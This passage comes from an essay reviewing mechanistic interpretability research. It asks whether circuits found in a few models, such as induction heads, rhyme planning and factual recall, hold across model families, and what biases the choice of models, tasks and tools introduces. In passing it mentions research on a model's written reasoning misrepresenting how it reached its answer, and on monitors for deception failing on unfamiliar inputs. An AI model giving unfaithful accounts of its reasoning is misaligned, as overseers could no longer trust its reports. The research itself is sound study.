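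All five methods score 0.02 or 0.03 in GPT-2 small, but they range from 0.01 to 0.57 in Qwen (lower is better). The method that isolates whole paths ties for the best of these scores in GPT-2 small but does only a little better than random selection in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues found a similar decline in performance for patching connections one at a time, which scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen. A developer who tested only on GPT-2 small would have missed both failures.

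In GPT-2 small and Llama, simple attribution patching also looks as good as the versions with integrated gradients, but it does clearly worse in Qwen. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen is larger than GPT-2 small and smaller than Llama.

The ranking of methods can also change between tasks within one model. On the harder ARC questions in Llama 3.1 8B, simple attribution patching scored 0.18, while the two versions with integrated gradients scored 0.22 and 0.37. Mueller and colleagues still found that the version that works on inputs was best on average, so it is a reasonable default, but the benchmark doesn't identify a method that is best for every model and task. Only three teams entered this part of the competition, and several methods have results for only one or two models.

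The benchmark's other part tests methods for locating a particular variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in addition. Directions trained on labelled examples of the variable worked best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons, so having ready-made autoencoders gave a model no advantage on this test.

### Other architectures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers that predict the next token. Masked diffusion models differ modestly: they are also transformers, but they fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the same early MLP site for facts in two of them, LLaDA and Dream, as in next-token models, although its effect was weaker and recall was more spread out. Dream isn't an independent case, because it was initialized from Qwen's parameters and shares Qwen's secondary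 contribution from attention.

A model built on an existing language model may not use a mechanism it inherits. LLaVA models add an image processor to an existing language model. *Too Late to Recall* found that when LLaVA models had to recall a fact about something in a picture, only the later of the two factual-recall sites was active. The researchers suspect that the image information reaches a usable form too late for the early MLPs. But Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used both sites for pictures as well as text.

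Mixture-of-experts models keep attention heads but replace the single MLP in many layers with several MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A researcher who claims that facts are in the early MLPs of such a model needs to specify which experts hold them, and whether the same experts handle the same fact in different sentences. Some of the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, use this design.

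Mamba and RWKV differ even more from the standard models because they have no attention heads. A researcher has to look for something else that does an induction head's job, without the familiar attention pattern to search for. Barez and colleagues list whether findings transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

### Which findings have a cross-family test?

The table leaves out differences between seeds. "Several families" means that researchers tested the finding in models from at least two families, even if the result was mixed.

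| Finding | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Several families** | | |
| Induction heads | GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-Neo | Attention pattern present; causal importance unclear in GPT-Neo |
| Successor heads | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 | Present in all three families |
| Main steps of the IOI circuit | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 160M to 2.8B | Similar steps; suppressing heads hurt the answer in GPT-2 small and help it elsewhere |
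| Factual recall in early MLPs | GPT, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, LLaDA, Dream | MLPs matter across families; attention's share in Qwen disputed |
| Circuits for wrap-around arithmetic | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama | 52% to 82% similar in structure |
| Ranking of circuit-finding methods | GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma, Llama | Changes with the model and the task |
| **One family** | | |
| IOI steps stay stable during training | Pythia 160M to 2.8B | Stable, although individual heads change roles |
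| IOI heads reused for naming colours | GPT-2 medium | 25 of 32 heads shared |
| Component-level account of the Clock algorithm | GPT-J | Answer helix also found in two other models |
| Shared circuit for sums in symbols, code and words | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Same trends at all three sizes |

Published work probably makes findings seem to apply across models more than they do. A researcher who can't find a known circuit in a new model has to rule out other explanations, such as a bug, unsuitable prompts or a method that works poorly in that model, as two of the methods did in Qwen. That takes a lot of work for a result that may not seem worth a paper. Choe and colleagues had an easier result to publish because they could report a different mechanism in Qwen, not only the absence of the expected one.

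## Which mechanisms does the choice of model favour or hide?

In a cross-family test, researchers take a mechanism already found, usually in a standard model, and look for it in other model families. This can show that the mechanism is absent elsewhere, but it can't reveal mechanisms that nobody has looked for. Researchers could therefore replicate findings very reliably and still know little about how large models work.

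### High transfer, low coverage

Suppose a larger model has 100 mechanisms and a small model has 40, 30 of which also exist in the larger model. Researchers find 20 of the small model's mechanisms, look for them in the larger model, and find 15.

transfer rate = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

coverage = 15 ÷ 100 = 15%

A 75% transfer rate can make the small model look well worth studying even when the researchers know little about the larger one. The rate would still be 75% if the larger model had 1,000 mechanisms, but the researchers would know only 1.5% of them. Studying the small model more thoroughly increases coverage only up to a limit. If the larger model has 100 mechanisms, finding all 40 in the small model would leave the transfer rate at 75% and raise coverage to only 30%, because the other 70 exist only in the larger model.

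Transfer tests check whether mechanisms already found in one model also appear in a larger one, so they can't measure what researchers missed. To estimate that, researchers would have to start from the larger model, for example by picking behaviours at random from its ordinary use and seeing how many they could explain. Mechanisms are also hard to count. The IOI circuit, for example, could be one mechanism or seven.

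The known mechanisms are probably not a random sample of all mechanisms, which makes low coverage matter more. Researchers can find a mechanism only if the model performs the behaviour it produces, someone chooses that behaviour as a task, and the tools detect the mechanism. Suppose simple mechanisms have an 80% chance of meeting each condition and complicated ones a 40% chance. Researchers would then find about 51% of the simple mechanisms and 6% of the complicated ones, so a twofold difference for each condition becomes an eightfold difference overall.

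### Abilities that the studied models lack

Work on planning provides the clearest evidence that the choice of model can hide a mechanism. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, selects a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, and changing that feature changed the line that followed.

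In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They replaced a model's activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. When they replaced the activations at every layer, Gemma 3 27B switched 67% of the time, and none of the other 13 models switched more than 7% of the time. Most of those 13 relied on the last word of the first line, since replacing the activations at that word often changed the rhyme.

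Size alone can't explain why Gemma 3 27B used the line break, because Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large and didn't. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. The Gemma models split a comma and a line break into two tokens, while the other families merge them, but Gemma 3 12B never switched. The study used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, and Gemma 3 27B is a single training run that might be unusual. Still, the study directly shows bias from the choice of model, because a researcher who picked any of the other 13 models would have missed a mechanism that exists in at least one open model.

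Small models can also fail at a behaviour altogether. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant", so choosing the right article depends on a later word. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Of the five sizes whose internals the researchers examined, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. In that model, features for the planned word were active before the article and helped to produce it.

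The smaller models contained parts of the mechanism even though they didn't yet show the behaviour reliably. When Hanna and Ameisen took cases that the 4B and 8B models had got wrong and made the planning features five times as active, the models became much more likely to output "an". But a researcher who started with the 4B model would have had little reason to look for the mechanism behind an answer that it often got wrong. Hanna and Ameisen themselves also couldn't study some of the behaviours reported in Claude, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, because Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggled with tasks of that complexity.

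It is less clear how much researchers miss by studying base models, which haven't had chat or reasoning training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines attention heads that emerge during reasoning training and so can't be found in the base model. But it also cites evidence that training on problems with checkable answers mostly activates or rearranges abilities the base model already has. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar finding, that further training improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. If this is right, base models would contain most of the finished model's components, though perhaps arranged differently.

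### Tasks chosen because they are easy to analyse

Sharkey and colleagues use the phrase "streetlight interpretability" to criticise how researchers choose tasks, not models. They say that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes finding circuits look easier than it is. Attempts to explain arbitrary behaviour have been less successful. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, apply the phrase more broadly, to hand-picked results from toy models, and warn that such work could miss phenomena that appear only in realistic settings. Both criticisms are expert judgements, and neither paper measures how much these choices have distorted the field's conclusions.

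In their syntax review, Graichen and colleagues describe the coverage of grammatical phenomena as "severely imbalanced". Most studies examine formal properties such as parts of speech, agreement and word order, which are relatively easy to test with existing software, especially in English. Far fewer cover negation, ellipsis or what a pronoun refers to, where grammar interacts with meaning.

The popular topics also tend to be the ones that models handle best. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning, such as quantifiers. A reader who knew only the popular topics would therefore overestimate how well language models handle grammar.

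Language has a similar effect. About two-thirds of the studies tested only models trained on a single language, usually English. Graichen and colleagues also compared accuracy across 113 languages and found that it rose by roughly 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how well digital resources support a language.

These figures show that researchers study some topics less than others and that models behave differently on the neglected ones, but not that those topics depend on different mechanisms. Graichen and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found, in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a mechanism for subject–verb agreement that worked in both English and Spanish. Pushing the activations for a Spanish sentence in the direction found in English changed whether the model predicted a singular or plural verb. But Spanish has plenty of training text, so the result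 is weak evidence about languages that have hardly any. Only 19% of the reviewed studies intervened on a model, so there is little causal evidence to compare for most of these topics.

The preference for short templates and one-token answers is another source of bias, although a short task can still reveal long-range computation. Hanna and Ameisen's test has a one-token answer, "a" or "an", but it reveals planning because the right choice depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. Most templates weren't designed to reveal planning.

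### What the tools fail to detect

Even with the right model and task, researchers can miss the mechanism with the usual tools. Ma and Rui tried to find the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Patching heads one at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyming word, and patched the highest-ranked ones together. Patching three heads had almost no effect, but patching five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter test, which isolated the path through those five heads, changed it 57% of the time. Replacing the model's whole activation at the best single layer changed it 63% of the time, so the five heads account for most of the effect.

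The usual screen of single heads would have missed all five.

Probes were misleading in the opposite direction. Patching showed that, among the largest models of the three families, only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Yet in all three, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme much better than a probe at the next position, which looked like planning. Probes also find only what researchers have thought to look for, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, because someone must first label examples of the concept.

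Dictionaries can miss things because of the model they were trained on. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* describes a search for the circuit that makes a small Gemma model refuse harmful requests, which found little of interest. The essay also says that dictionaries trained on base models don't capture the direction associated with refusal, and that other researchers have confirmed this. Those dictionaries may still reconstruct a chat model's activations well overall, as the Llama Scope tests found, because refusal is only a small part of what the activations contain.

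The three sources of bias also affect one another. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3, partly because no similarly capable model family had the transcoders they needed. The available tools therefore influenced their choice of model, and the model's abilities then limited which tasks they could study.

### Neglected human genes

Nobody has a list of all the mechanisms in a language model, so nobody can count the neglected ones. Biologists can count neglected genes because sequencing the human genome gave them a nearly complete list. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that 5% of human protein-coding genes accounted for half of the publications, while 27% had never received a full publication. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

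The researchers then tested whether they could predict the number of publications about a gene from its physical, chemical and biological properties, such as its length and how much of its product the body's tissues contain. They trained a model on 430 of these properties and tested it on genes left out of the training. The predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. A model using only 15 properties did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.61. Scientists had long suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

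Research on other species mattered even more. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in animals such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. Human genes with no known counterpart in another species received significantly less attention. These genes are the closest parallel to mechanisms that exist only in large models, which researchers cannot find by starting with a small one.

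A gene's importance did have some influence on how much it was studied. The most-studied genes were roughly three to five times as likely as the least-studied ones to show genetic signs of importance, but the gap in attention was much wider. A similar model's predictions of how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding more than 3,000 measures of known links to disease raised this only to 0.73, and using the disease measures alone gave 0.43. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet scientists had only recently begun to investigate what it does.

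Better instruments didn't stop researchers from neglecting little-studied genes. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, these genes often turn up in experiments that scan the whole genome, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers also left genes flagged by genome-wide data unexamined if those genes weren't already popular before the pandemic. Something similar could happen in circuit tracing, where a researcher may get hundreds of active features and choose a few to explain.

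The comparison has limits. The gene studies rely on correlations, so they can't prove that convenience caused the neglect, and some of the neglected genes may not be worth studying. Species also share genes through common ancestry, whereas separately trained networks resemble each other only if their data and training lead them to similar solutions. Gene research shows that a large field can concentrate on convenient subjects for decades, but we can only infer that interpretability has done so to the same degree.

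### A result that depended on Qwen

Researchers who train models to reason also have a default model, and in their field the effect of relying on it has been measured. They usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Many papers tested new versions of this method mainly or only on Qwen models, which are open and good at mathematics.

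Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding selected wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. The same misleading rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

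The researchers traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with misleading rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

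To test this explanation, they made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." No training was involved.

| Model | Usual score on MATH-500 | Score when starting with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

The habit helped the specialised Qwen model and hurt the other three, including a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size.

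Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain that this limit biases training towards whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. For Qwen2.5-Math, strengthening existing habits meant writing more code, which happened to raise its score.

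Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen some of the test problems during its original training, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how misleading rewards could activate memorised answers inside the network. Some of the original results fit that explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training problems that its researchers believed Qwen hadn't seen, so memorisation may not be the only cause.

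Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a different objection, that papers of this kind measure gains from a starting score that is too low. They say a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from a better prompt alone. This is a serious concern for Qwen2.5-Math, whose starting score was so sensitive to the prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it.

All three explanations concern something particular to Qwen, so none of them supports the general conclusion a researcher might have drawn from Qwen alone. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods on other model families. Both methods gave strong gains on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did little on the others. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several families and including random rewards as a control.

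This is direct evidence that a default model can make a model-specific effect look general. The study measured test scores and written answers, not internal mechanisms, so it doesn't directly show the same for circuits. It also concerns a finding that the choice of model favoured, whereas most choices of model would have hidden the mechanism that the planning study found.

### Would universality make the bias small?

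If strong universality were true, the choice between similarly capable models would hardly matter, because they would all contain the same features and circuits. There is some evidence for this view. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far more capable model. Researchers who had studied only Gemma would have had a reasonable idea of what to expect in Claude.

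The couplet result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the universality hypothesis. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B are similar in size and both can write rhymes, but they store the information they use in different places. Even if the hypothesis were true, studying a small model couldn't reveal the mechanisms behind abilities it lacks. In the example with 100 mechanisms, universality might remove the 10 found only in the small model, but the larger model would still have 70 that the small one doesn't. Universality also wouldn't correct for the choice of tasks and tools, because researchers who asked the same questions with the same methods would tend to miss the same things in every model.

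Work inside AI companies provides a partial check, because their researchers can study the models that people use. For example, Anthropic found that a production model plans its rhymes when writing couplets, which gave outside researchers a reason to look for the same planning in open models. Without that report, researchers could have mistaken the lack of evidence from small models for evidence that language models don't plan their rhymes.

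But company researchers also choose tasks they expect to be able to explain, and they use many of the same tools. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on a closed model and don't know which investigations failed or went unpublished. The essay on leaving mechanistic interpretability adds that products now combine language models with tools, search and other software, so even a complete account of the network would leave out part of the system.

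The size of the overall bias therefore remains unknown. Ma and Rui's experiments show that particular models and tools can hide a particular mechanism, and the syntax review shows that researchers favour certain topics and languages. It is reasonable to infer from this evidence that the known circuits give an unrepresentative picture of what large models do. To test this, researchers would have to select behaviours from a capable model regardless of how easy they are to explain, and publish their failures as well as their successes.

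## How general a claim can a few models support?

Circuit researchers study particular trained networks but rarely care only about those networks. People read about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small mostly because it might teach them something about language models in general. Trott asks what would justify generalizing from particular networks.

He starts from a distinction in psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A list of 26 heads and their roles is a good description of one case. To use it as evidence for a law, a researcher has to say which other networks the law covers.

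Trott points out that language models have no defined population to sample from, whereas a pollster can draw names from a list of a state's registered voters. The population could include every transformer ever trained, every one that could be trained, or only the ones people use. A mechanism might be common in one of these groups and rare in another. Without a definition, nobody can say what a representative sample would look like. Cognitive scientists have had a similar problem, because they long drew conclusions about human minds mainly from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

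### What makes two circuits the same?

Researchers also have to decide what to look for in a second model. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track which adjectives belong to which noun. Head numbers are arbitrary, so if the finding generalises, something other than those numbers must carry over.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since no two brains are identical. They compare cells by the genes they express, by their connections and by when they fire. Trott proposes five similar ways that circuits in two models can correspond. The table applies them to the imaginary noun heads.

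| Correspondence | What the circuits share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Disabling the heads makes both models lose track of which adjective goes with which noun |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | The heads are about halfway up both networks |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads appear in both models after about 2 billion tokens |
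| Relational | Their connections to other components | The heads in both models read from previous token heads |
| Configurational | Their place in the space of possible weights or activations | The heads' parameters lie in the same region in both models |

Trott treats function as the minimum and the other four as extra grounds for confidence. A finding can generalise in one respect and fail in another. In his experiment, for example, previous token heads formed at the same time in every Pythia run but in different layers.

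Induction heads correspond well across models in function, in when they form during training, and in relative position. They also work with a previous-token head, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because if researchers define induction heads partly by that connection, every one they find will have it. Trott knows of no study that has tested configurational correspondence.

Trott suggests that other mechanisms are likely to generalise if, like induction, they operate directly on tokens and clearly help a model predict the next one. He thinks mechanisms defined through abstract human concepts are less likely to generalise. This is a reasonable guess, but so far his framework mostly supplies terms for describing how mechanisms generalise. He says a sign of progress would be a family tree of models that researchers could use to predict which pairs share which mechanisms.

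### Would automation make generalising unnecessary?

Trott argues that generality matters because interpretability research has long treated universal circuits as a goal. Trott accepts that it wouldn't matter if the field only described individual cases.

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) make a better case for studying single models in depth. They point to patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner studied for over fifty years and whose memory loss revealed what the hippocampus does. Group studies average over patients with different injuries, which can hide what one patient would show. They also argue that models deserve study because people rely on them, and ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time.

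That second argument supports research on widely used models more than research on GPT-2 small. The comparison with H.M. also depends on human brains having much the same anatomy, whereas the number of heads needed for the IOI task ranged from one to five across ten runs of one Pythia recipe. Biecek and colleagues accept that single cases generate hypotheses and that group studies test how general those hypotheses are, so they don't really disagree with Trott.

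A more practical objection is that if software could find the circuits in any new model, researchers could examine each model directly and wouldn't need to guess from others. Trott replies that they would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results, and that being able to explain why two models differ is a measure of understanding. Both points are fair, but a company that only wants to check its own model could ignore them.

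A stronger reply is that automated methods don't yet produce consistent results on a single model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 15,840 combinations of settings for automated circuit discovery, all on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. In 73% of the pairs of analyses compared, the two analyses led to different claims. Fixing the most influential choice, the measure of success, lowered that rate by only about 14 percentage points. When a method's results differ between two models, the difference may therefore come from the settings.

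Automation also can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers choosing a training recipe must generalise from existing models to predict what it will produce.

### What can researchers learn by counting families?

Suppose researchers could draw model families at random from a well-defined population, and a finding held in all *k* of the families they tested. If it holds in a share *p* of all families, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is only 5%:

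lower bound = 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>

| Families tested, all with the finding | 95% lower bound on the share of families that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

Researchers found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", in all three model families they tested. Even if those families were a random sample, the result would be compatible with 63% of families lacking such heads. When only one family has been tested, the count alone supports almost no conclusion about other families.

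Failures matter a great deal in samples this small. If a finding holds in four families out of five instead of all five, the bound drops from 55% to 34%. If the researcher never publishes the failure, readers see four successes out of four and calculate a bound of 47%.

The same formula works for retrained models, but the population is then all the runs that one training recipe would produce. If a finding holds in all ten runs of Pythia-160M, it probably holds in at least 74% of that population. Random sampling is a realistic assumption here, because nobody picks a seed for the network it will produce. But the ten runs still count as only one model family.

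### Why twelve models can count as three or four

Many papers test several sizes from each family and report the total number of models. Models in a family share a developer, a design and usually much of their training text, so the second one adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

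Here *n* is the total number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ* measures how alike models in the same family are, from 0 for no more alike than models from different families to 1 for identical. For twelve models in three families of four, with *ρ* = 0.8, the effective number of models is 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 3.5.

The correction was designed for averages, so applying it to the bound above gives only a rough estimate of the loss. The lower bound would be 78% with twelve independent successes, but it is about 43% with 3.5.

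The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured *ρ* for circuits, and it probably differs from one finding to another. The formula is still useful for deciding which models to study. With *ρ* at 0.8, adding more sizes from the same three families could never raise the effective number of models above 3.75, while spreading the twelve models over six families would raise it to 6.7. A researcher who can add one more model should therefore usually choose one from a new family.

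### When theory can do more than counting

These bounds are optimistic because the available models are not a random sample. As Trott says, developers release models for research or commercial reasons, not to represent the range of possible models. Researchers then pick models that are popular and easy to run. Some families, such as Dream and Qwen, also aren't independent of each other. No formula can correct for these problems without some knowledge of how the tested models differ from the rest.

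Counting also leaves out any reason for expecting a result. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of bismuth can be confident about the next sample without testing 59, because chemistry explains why samples of an element behave alike.

Interpretability has only fragments of a theory of why findings from a few models should hold in others. The best case is induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier sequences. Text often repeats itself, so a model that can copy will predict it better. This is a good reason to expect some copying mechanism in an untested model family, but a weaker reason to expect that an attention head does the copying, and it gives no reason to expect one in an architecture without attention.

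*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, argues that the field should aim for causal explanations that predict new phenomena and hold across model instances. It cites scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss from early signals, as proof that prediction is possible, but concedes that nobody has done the same for capabilities, biases or safety. Until someone does, most claims about circuits have to rest on counting the models in which they hold, despite the problems with that method.

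### Matching the wording to the evidence

Papers often word their claims in ways that allow a stronger reading than the experiment supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing each with three levels of evidence. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows an association. If changing those activations produces more refusals, that shows the effect of an intervention under the tested conditions. The claim that a particular jailbreak prompt would have failed if the activations had been different is counterfactual and needs further assumptions.

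In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, about half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. For example, a patching experiment can identify *a* set of components that changes the behaviour, but papers often call it *the* circuit, which implies that no other set would do. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. They had to assign strengths to verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

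Names for components can also overstate the evidence. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assign an attention head a role just because disabling it hurts performance and a probe can read the relevant information from it. They should first run matched interventions that test the role itself.

The ladder concerns cause and effect within a model. The number and variety of models tested also limit the conclusions a paper can support, as these findings from earlier studies illustrate.

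| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | "In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, swapping three heads switches the answer on 90.5% of the tested prompts." | "GPT-2 uses three heads for this task." |
| Several seeds | "Across ten runs of Pythia-160M, the smallest sufficient set we found had one to five heads." | "Small language models need one to five heads." |
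| Several families | "The GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models we tested have successor heads." | "Language models have successor heads." |
| The target model | "In Gemma 3 27B, patching five heads changed the rhyme 46% of the time on our couplets." | "Models of this size plan their rhymes." |

The last row is also a single instance, but it can be the most useful evidence when a company or regulator wants to know about one deployed model. A test in that model is more useful to them than replications in a dozen others, because they don't need to generalize to other models. The result applies only to the version tested, so further training is a reason to repeat the test.

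Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist on which authors would have to state whether their main results depend on generalising. Authors can answer no if they claim only that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time. They have to answer yes if they expect the behaviour to recur, or if they attribute a capacity or trait to the model. By this standard, many papers that seem to describe one model make general claims.

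### New inputs and new architectures

A finding also has to generalise across inputs, even within one network. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish word for "the". Suppose that in the available text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which wouldn't. More examples of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, so the researcher needs sentences where only one of the two concepts applies.

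In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list this kind of fragility among the field's open problems. Monitors and steering methods can work well on familiar inputs and much worse when the inputs change. The survey also describes a trade-off in which probes take little compute and are fairly robust but give only a coarse picture, while circuit discovery gives more detail but can take too much compute on the most capable models. They also warn that if models share algorithms but not representations, even a complete account of one model may not generalise to others.

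The survey raises a similar problem about dictionaries and transcoders. Researchers who use them to trace a circuit are studying a simpler substitute for the model, which can produce the same output through different computations. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in the substitute therefore doesn't show that the real model lacks one. Drawing conclusions about the model from its substitute is also generalising from one network to another, although papers seldom treat it that way.

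Barez and colleagues report some encouraging results for other architectures. Researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and some circuit tests to models such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. But a method can work on a new architecture even if the findings from the old one don't hold there. For instance, an editing technique that works in Mamba doesn't show that Mamba stores facts the way GPT-2 does.

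The results of activation patching are harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, even though these models are also transformers. Patching an activation in one layer can change which experts the model uses in later layers. The researcher then can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the patched information or because later layers used different experts.

### Which extra tests are worth their cost?

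For small models, repeating an experiment on other seeds gives the most information for the effort, because the Pythia runs already exist and the tests take little compute. Doing so can quickly show that a result is specific to one network, but it provides little evidence about other model families. For large models, the retrained runs usually don't exist.

Testing other families takes more work, but it addresses the claim that most readers care about. Shared remote services have made it easier to include large models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) is an example of such a replication for behaviour. The original study tested a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The replication tested 41 open-weight models, which made it possible to see where a given effect fell within the whole range. Because those models come from a smaller number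 of families, they provide less evidence than 41 independent models would.

Training a whole population of models takes even more compute, but it can reveal things that no single network would. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. They used 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay (a training setting that shrinks the parameters), with 15 runs of each. A model could classify the training data correctly either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on data of this kind.

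The researchers then tested the models on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested. Most models clearly followed one rule or the other, and a few used only the first bracket. Attention patterns on the ordinary data helped predict which rule a model would follow. Some heads distinguished places where too many brackets had closed from other places, and models with such a head were more likely to use the nesting rule. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

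Disabling the attention patterns worsened performance on the nesting rule, as expected, in models with heads that always focused on the errors. But it improved performance in models with a more common type of head, whose focus depended on how the string ended. The presence of these heads predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads lowered its performance. A researcher who studied only one model of this second type might have disabled the pattern, seen the improvement and concluded that the pattern had nothing to do with learning to nest.

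The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar data would have missed most of its effect. In a second population of 79 models that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted the rule, but disabling the pattern changed almost nothing.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were artificial, with known rules, and that single heads probably matter less in larger models. Training 270 copies of a model like Llama would be too expensive. Population studies are therefore most useful for learning how much chance and training settings can matter, before researchers test a few specific predictions in larger models.

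Writing those predictions down first takes almost no computing. The bounds above assume that researchers decided in advance what would count as a success. If a test has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck in each model family, the chance that it succeeds by luck in all three families is 0.8%. But a researcher who can try five independent versions in each family, and report whichever works, has a 30% chance of succeeding in all three.

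*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registering predictions becomes more necessary, rather than pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. The argument applies equally to circuit tests on small models. Researchers can still explore, as long as they label it as exploration in their papers.

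Some interpretability papers already work this way. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which examines sign errors in mathematics, fixed six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each of its models before looking at the held-out data. It reports the misses as well as the passes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) goes further and holds back three whole training runs for a later replication. These runs used the same settings, but their results haven't been examined.

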